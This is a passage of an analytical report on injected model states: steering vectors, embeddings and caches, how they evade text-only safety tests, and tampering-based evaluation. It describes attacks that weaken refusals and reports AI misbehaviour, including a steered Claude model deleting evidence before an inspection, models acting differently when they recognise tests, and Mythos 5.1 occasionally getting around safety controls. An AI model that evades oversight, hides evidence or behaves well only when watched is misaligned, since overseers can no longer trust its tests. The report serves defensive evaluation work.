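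But an attacker can store a harmful vector as plain data. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, an ordinary steering vector made to promote a brand got the model to name that brand in 89% of answers. The model refused only 64% of unsafe requests with that vector, compared with 100% with the more elaborate file, so a refusal test might have exposed the vector. A company can't rely on every malicious vector having such a side effect.

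A host that does not need embeddings from customers can leave the option off, which removes this route for injection and the memory-safety problems that come with it. vLLM's security guide also warns against letting untrusted clients load adapters while the server is running. vLLM's API key protects only some of the server's functions, and it does not protect one that can update the model's weights. The guide therefore recommends a proxy that blocks everything customers don't need.

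vLLM's transfers of KV caches between a company's own servers are insecure by default, so the guide tells operators to use an isolated network. This would make it harder to alter a cache in transit, as in the attack that Ganesh and colleagues tested. Where several customers share a server, the host can add a secret value to each customer's requests so that they do not reuse each other's cached prefixes. vLLM offers this optional feature mainly to stop customers from guessing one another's prompts by timing the answers.

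A host can log the hash of every vector file used in each conversation, along with the steering strength and where the software added the vector. An auditor can then rerun the conversation with the same files and reproduce the model's behaviour. The steering no longer counts as an injected state once it is logged, but a monitor that reads only the text would still miss it.

The host also has to keep a copy of the file, because nobody can reconstruct a vector from its hash. A steering vector takes only about 8 kilobytes at a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number. A customer's embeddings for a prompt with 1,000 positions take about 8 megabytes, perhaps 2,000 times as much as the equivalent text. A host with many customers could store hashes for all requests and keep the vectors only for a random sample and for conversations that another monitor flagged.

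A company can ask the model the same questions with and without the file loaded, then compare the answers. The answers without the file also give a reliable clean rate, which is hard to get from ordinary traffic. In the experiment with the smallest increase, the brand appeared in 53% of answers without the file and 71% with it. By the same calculation as before, a tester who knows which brand to check needs about 100 answers on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

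The questions have to cover more than the advertised function. In this case, shopping questions would have revealed the problem and safety questions would not. A file that reacts only to a rare trigger, such as a backdoored soft prompt, could still pass. The company also needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the file or the steering strength.

These measures address different risks, so none can replace the others. Data-only formats and disabled interfaces are the easiest to adopt and prevent some attacks entirely. The paired test is the only one that examines what a vector does, and logged files let the company investigate anything the test missed.

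### European rules

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could begin enforcing them only a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code's Safety and Security chapter sets out how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is not aimed mainly at small companies that host an open-weight model with a downloaded steering file.

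That company may still have duties under the Act. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a business that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider, but only for its own modifications. The firm also says open-source models are generally exempt from the Code, apart from a brief mention in the copyright chapter.

A rule about modified models is harder to apply to a steering vector than to a fine-tuned copy. The vector can change the model's answers just as much, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can add or remove it between requests. Regulators who looked only for changed weights would miss it. A duty to record every component that affects the model's answers would cover steering vectors, soft prompts and adapters.

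### What open access makes possible

Open weights let people inject vectors and also study the problem. Most of the experiments on refusal directions, soft prompts, compressed prompts and altered caches used open-weight models. Without the weights, outside researchers could not have found that harmless steering vectors weaken refusals, or developed a repair such as CAST.

Open weights can also help a customer check a host. If the customer knows which model the host claims to run and what the system prompt contains, they can run the same questions through their own clean copy and compare the answers. Detecting a subtle shift would take many answers. Customers of a closed model can't make this comparison because they have no clean copy.

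Open weights also have commercial benefits. A company can adjust a model's tone or output format with a small file instead of paying to retrain it, and a hospital or law firm can keep confidential text on its own computers. Restricting access to weights that are already public would take these benefits away while doing little to stop a determined private user, who can keep an existing copy. For a hosted model, a better option is to leave the weights open to researchers and customers but restrict who may add vectors to the copy the host runs.

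## What text-only testing can and cannot establish

An operator who decides which vectors may reach a model still has to find out how the model behaves with them. Most safety tests leave this open, because the tester sends text and judges the text that comes back. The argument that such tests are incomplete runs as follows:

1. Developers base their safety claims largely on tests that use only text.
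2. Some deployed systems also accept vectors or caches that did not occur in those tests.
3. A model can behave differently when it receives such a state.
4. The tests therefore do not show how safely those systems behave.

### How strong the argument is

Developers rely heavily on text-only testing. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that most risk evaluations search for inputs that produce harmful behaviour. Meta reportedly did not try tampering with Llama 2 and Llama 3 before it published their weights.

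Evidence can also come from sources other than text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for considering severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. One is the company's alignment assessment, which looks for harmful tendencies in a model and since 2025 has also included examining the model's activations. The other three concern earlier models and the training process.

Some systems accept inputs other than text, including servers with vLLM's embeddings option turned on, programs that load other people's steering files, and agents that exchange caches. Text-only tests can miss the states these inputs produce. This doesn't depend on the proof that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation, because a state that some obscure prompt would produce is still untested if no tester tried that prompt.

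There is good evidence that steering can change behaviour, since even vectors made for harmless purposes can weaken refusals. Many other vectors changed little, so an operator can't assume that an untested state is either dangerous or safe.

The conclusion follows, but it is about missing evidence and not about proven danger. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind that customers send, and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of this result would be

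(1 − p)^1000

which is 5% when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such requests lead to harm. This p is the rate with no injected state. With a steering vector loaded, the rate could be the same or far higher, and sending another 10,000 requests without the vector would not help to settle it.

### Why a text-only service is different

The argument is much weaker for a closed service that accepts only text. If the server computes every vector from the text of the conversation, just as in the tests, customers cannot supply any of the missing states.

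Text tests of such a service still cannot cover every prompt. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, and Che and colleagues point out that searching through prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst behaviour a prompt could cause. This is the ordinary problem of choosing good test prompts, and better text tests can reduce it.

A service that looks text-only to its customers may also add internal states. The host might steer the model, compress long prompts, or reuse a cache that another customer's text has influenced. Tests cover these features only if they were switched on during testing.

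| System | States that text tests may miss | What good results support |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service that computes every state from the conversation's text | None | Safe behaviour on similar text |
| Closed service that steers, compresses prompts or shares caches between customers | The host's own vectors and caches | The same, if the tests ran with these features on |
| Server that accepts embeddings or loads third-party files | Vectors from customers or suppliers | Safe behaviour for text requests with no such file loaded |
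| Open-weight model | Any vector, and any change to the weights | Safe behaviour of an unmodified copy on similar text |

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the last row applies to the thief's copy.

A deployed system can differ from the tested model even without an injected vector. Claude Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers that can pass a conversation to another model, so Anthropic repeated its automated behavioural tests with the classifiers switched on. Several scores became slightly worse because the replacement model was sometimes less well aligned than Fable 5.1.

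### Testing a model by tampering with it

Che and colleagues propose testing language models by changing their activations or weights and measuring the resulting behaviour, much as engineers often test a structure under more stress than they expect in use. This directly tests the risks of an open-weight model. For a closed model, tampering might also reveal something about text attacks that nobody has invented yet.

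Their main experiment was about dangerous biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. Starting from Llama 3 8B, the researchers applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model during each. With one model that another team had published, this made 65. They attacked each model in eleven ways:

- Five attacks used text. Four were automated searches for effective prompts, and one was a prompt written by a person.
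- Two changed vectors, either at the embeddings or further inside the model.
- Four changed the weights. One removed some of them, one fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

The researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 0.25. The table shows the best version from each method:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy with no attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
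|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

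The unlearning score rewards a method for removing the knowledge and penalises it for damaging the model's other abilities:

score = (accuracy removed − general ability lost) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on dangerous material, lowered accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.06) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.84.

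A tester who used only the five text attacks would have concluded that RMU had removed most of the knowledge, since accuracy rose only from 0.26 to 0.34. Tampering raised it to 0.57. TAR resisted tampering best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble producing fluent text.

The tampering column gives the best result from six attacks, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights, was especially effective, so these figures do not measure what an injected state can do. They are most relevant to someone who has downloaded the weights and can train them, and less relevant to a server that accepts embeddings but keeps its weights fixed.

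Fine-tuning on biology papers probably worked mainly by recovering knowledge that was still largely intact, rather than by teaching the models the answers again. Even the smallest fine-tuning attack, which used only papers without hazardous material, raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The researchers also required each attack to work on any question, which makes it harder for the attack itself to supply the answers, as a soft prompt trained on a single answer can.

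### What tampering predicts about text attacks

Models that were more vulnerable to tampering through the two vector attacks, the removal of weights or fine-tuning on ordinary text also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious estimate of how much knowledge text attacks could recover. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two versions of this fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack.

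For a stricter check, the UK government's AI Security Institute contributed a text attack that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack in 60 of the 65 models. Correlations with this attack were weaker than before, and remained clear only for removing weights and for fine-tuning on ordinary text. The vector attacks, which most resemble an injected state, therefore predicted the success of an unfamiliar text attack less reliably.

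Che and colleagues also predicted the success of the strongest text attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. The gain was modest, and tampering results did not consistently help predict the average text attack's success. Tampering results were also poor predictors of results on a different set of biology questions from the institute.

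The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, and all descend from one Llama model. The researchers acknowledge that the results are not independent.

A second experiment, on refusals, used nine published versions of the same Llama model. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply. Fine-tuning was again more effective than the best of the five text attacks, except on the uncensored model. With so few models, the success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of those text attacks. It did correlate with the success of a strong commercial attack that works over several messages, but tampering was not usually more effective than that attack.

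Mishra and colleagues warn that a successful steering attack does not show that a customer could get the same result with a prompt. The clearest case is their hardened Llama model, which resisted a simple text attack but not steering. They recommend that benchmarks report weakness to prompts and weakness to steering separately, instead of combining them into one measure of how easily a model breaks.

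This is mostly compatible with the findings on tampering. Che and colleagues compare many models and find that those vulnerable to tampering also tend to be vulnerable to text attacks. Mishra and colleagues consider a single model and argue that successful steering does not prove that a suitable prompt exists. Both can be right, because a tendency across models need not hold for each one. A cautious estimate is also expected to be too high in some cases, and the hardened Llama model may be one of them.

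It may also be less of an exception than it looks. Che and colleagues included a model hardened by the same method and found that all the safety-trained models were vulnerable to some attack. Fine-tuning and the commercial text attack were among the most effective. A model's resistance to one simple text attack is weak evidence that no text would work.

Some disagreement remains about refusals, which are the main examples Mishra and colleagues use and the area where the evidence that tampering predicts text attacks is weakest. Their theorems concern adding vectors to a model with fixed weights, while the result for 64 of 65 models comes from changing the weights, so neither is a direct test of the other.

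When a model offered as a closed service fails under tampering, the developer has reason to search harder for a text attack but should not report the failure as a weakness that customers can exploit. For an open-weight model, the failure matters even if no text attack is found, because users can tamper with their own copies.

### Steering a model so that a test seems real

Evaluators also inject states into models because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception in its tests were partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

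A tester can discard transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure the effect of this unmentioned recognition. The researchers collected 14 vectors that seemed to represent ideas such as fiction, fakery or testing. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for its opposite, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model against these vectors, which should make a test seem more real.

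| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the invented scenarios, the model had been leaking a company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Without steering, it refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested, it deleted the files.

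As a control, the researchers steered the model with ten random features at the same strength as the other features. These caused no misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios, so a disturbance of that size was not enough on its own to cause them. The control is less direct for the four vectors made from pairs of sentences, because the researchers scaled those differently.

The 8% to 9% figure is uncertain, because eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, and the highest result from a set of vectors is usually partly due to luck. Even so, the figure did not exceed the rate of about 11% for the older, unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. In the sabotage scenarios, the older model misbehaved over 40% of the time. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the newer model's improvement. The most common failure was going along with harmful instructions,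 and the researchers found no sign that the model was strategically deceiving them.

Anthropic also acknowledges that a vector might combine the idea of a test with something related to good behaviour. Steering may also have made the model think less carefully. In the example with the deleted files, it wrote no reasoning about the deletion.

Later work on Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, makes this second explanation more plausible. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that steering towards feelings such as peacefulness made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect. A vector can therefore change how often a model misbehaves without changing whether it represents the situation as real. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that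 Anthropic again studied the effect of suppressing awareness of testing in that model.

More recent system cards differ in how they approach the problem:

- In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.
- For Claude Mythos 5, also in June, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness that the model did not always put into words.
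- In September, the white-box analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1 translated activations into text instead of changing them. In some transcripts, the model seemed to recognise a test of its refusals and complied anyway.

The result for Mythos 5.1 suggests that awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Knowing how often a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to correct the results.

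*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, criticises the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness of a test made the model's choices better or worse. Anthropic's reading of the activations linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Despite its problems, steering is one of the few ways to estimate the effect on those choices.

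### If a model can notice the steering

Rivera and Africa raise a further difficulty, which is that a model might notice the steering and behave differently because of it. Only someone with white-box access can steer a model, so the steering itself could suggest that a test is under way. As a simplification, the change that an evaluator measures has three parts:

steered rate − unsteered rate = a + d + n

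Here a is the effect the evaluator wants to measure, that of making the test seem real, d is the effect of disturbing the model, and n is the effect of the model detecting the steering. Random vectors give only a rough estimate of d, since they may affect deliberation differently from the chosen vector. They do not measure n unless the model detects them as often as it detects the chosen vector.

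Suppose misbehaviour rises by 8 percentage points because a steering vector makes the test seem real, but falls by 8 because the model notices the steering. The evaluator measures no change and may wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same when it thinks a situation is real. A null result could also mean that the vector failed to make the test seem real. An increase in misbehaviour is more informative, because it at least shows that the good results depended on conditions that steering can change.

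So far there is little evidence that n is large. Models without special training rarely report steering, and those that Rivera and Africa trained to detect it became easier to steer. Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind a model's report does not feed back into its computation in a way that would cancel the steering vector. But they did not test whether a model would use the signal to behave well during evaluations, and training could unintentionally teach it to do so.

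An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by checking whether the vector lowered the model's awareness of being tested, for example by translating its activations into text. They can also try the method on a model whose real behaviour is known, such as the one Hua et al. trained to act differently in tests. Records of real use provide evidence that does not depend on steering. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around safety controls, or starting other agents without permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

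### What a test report should state

Some reports already give much of the necessary information. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from September 23 and are based on information from Anthropic and access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. It identifies the version it tested and discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

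In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, Anthropic specifies which model each section evaluated. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic notes that it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, so readers can tell that those results describe the model and not the full service.

"API access" is less precise than it sounds, because some APIs accept embeddings. A report should also state:

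- **What clients can send:** text, images, embeddings, caches or adapters, and which of these the tests included.
- **What the host adds:** steering vectors, compressed prompts, and caches from other conversations or models, with a hash of each file and the steering strength.
- **Which attacks the testers tried:** separate results for text, for changes to activations and for changes to weights.
- **How evaluators steered the model:** the vectors, their strength, the results with random vectors, and the number of garbled transcripts left out.
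- **When the results expire:** the changes to the model, its files or its permitted inputs that would require new tests.

For a closed service, a two-sentence statement about inputs could say that customers can send only text, that the server reuses a cache only when the new request begins with the same tokens, and that the tests ran with the same settings. Anyone who later turns on an embeddings option would then know that the test results no longer cover the whole system.

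The developer of an open-weight model cannot make such a statement, because each user decides what the model receives. The developer can report how the unmodified model behaves with text and, separately, how much tampering it takes to change that behaviour. A company that hosts the model has to test its own combination of weights, files and permitted inputs.
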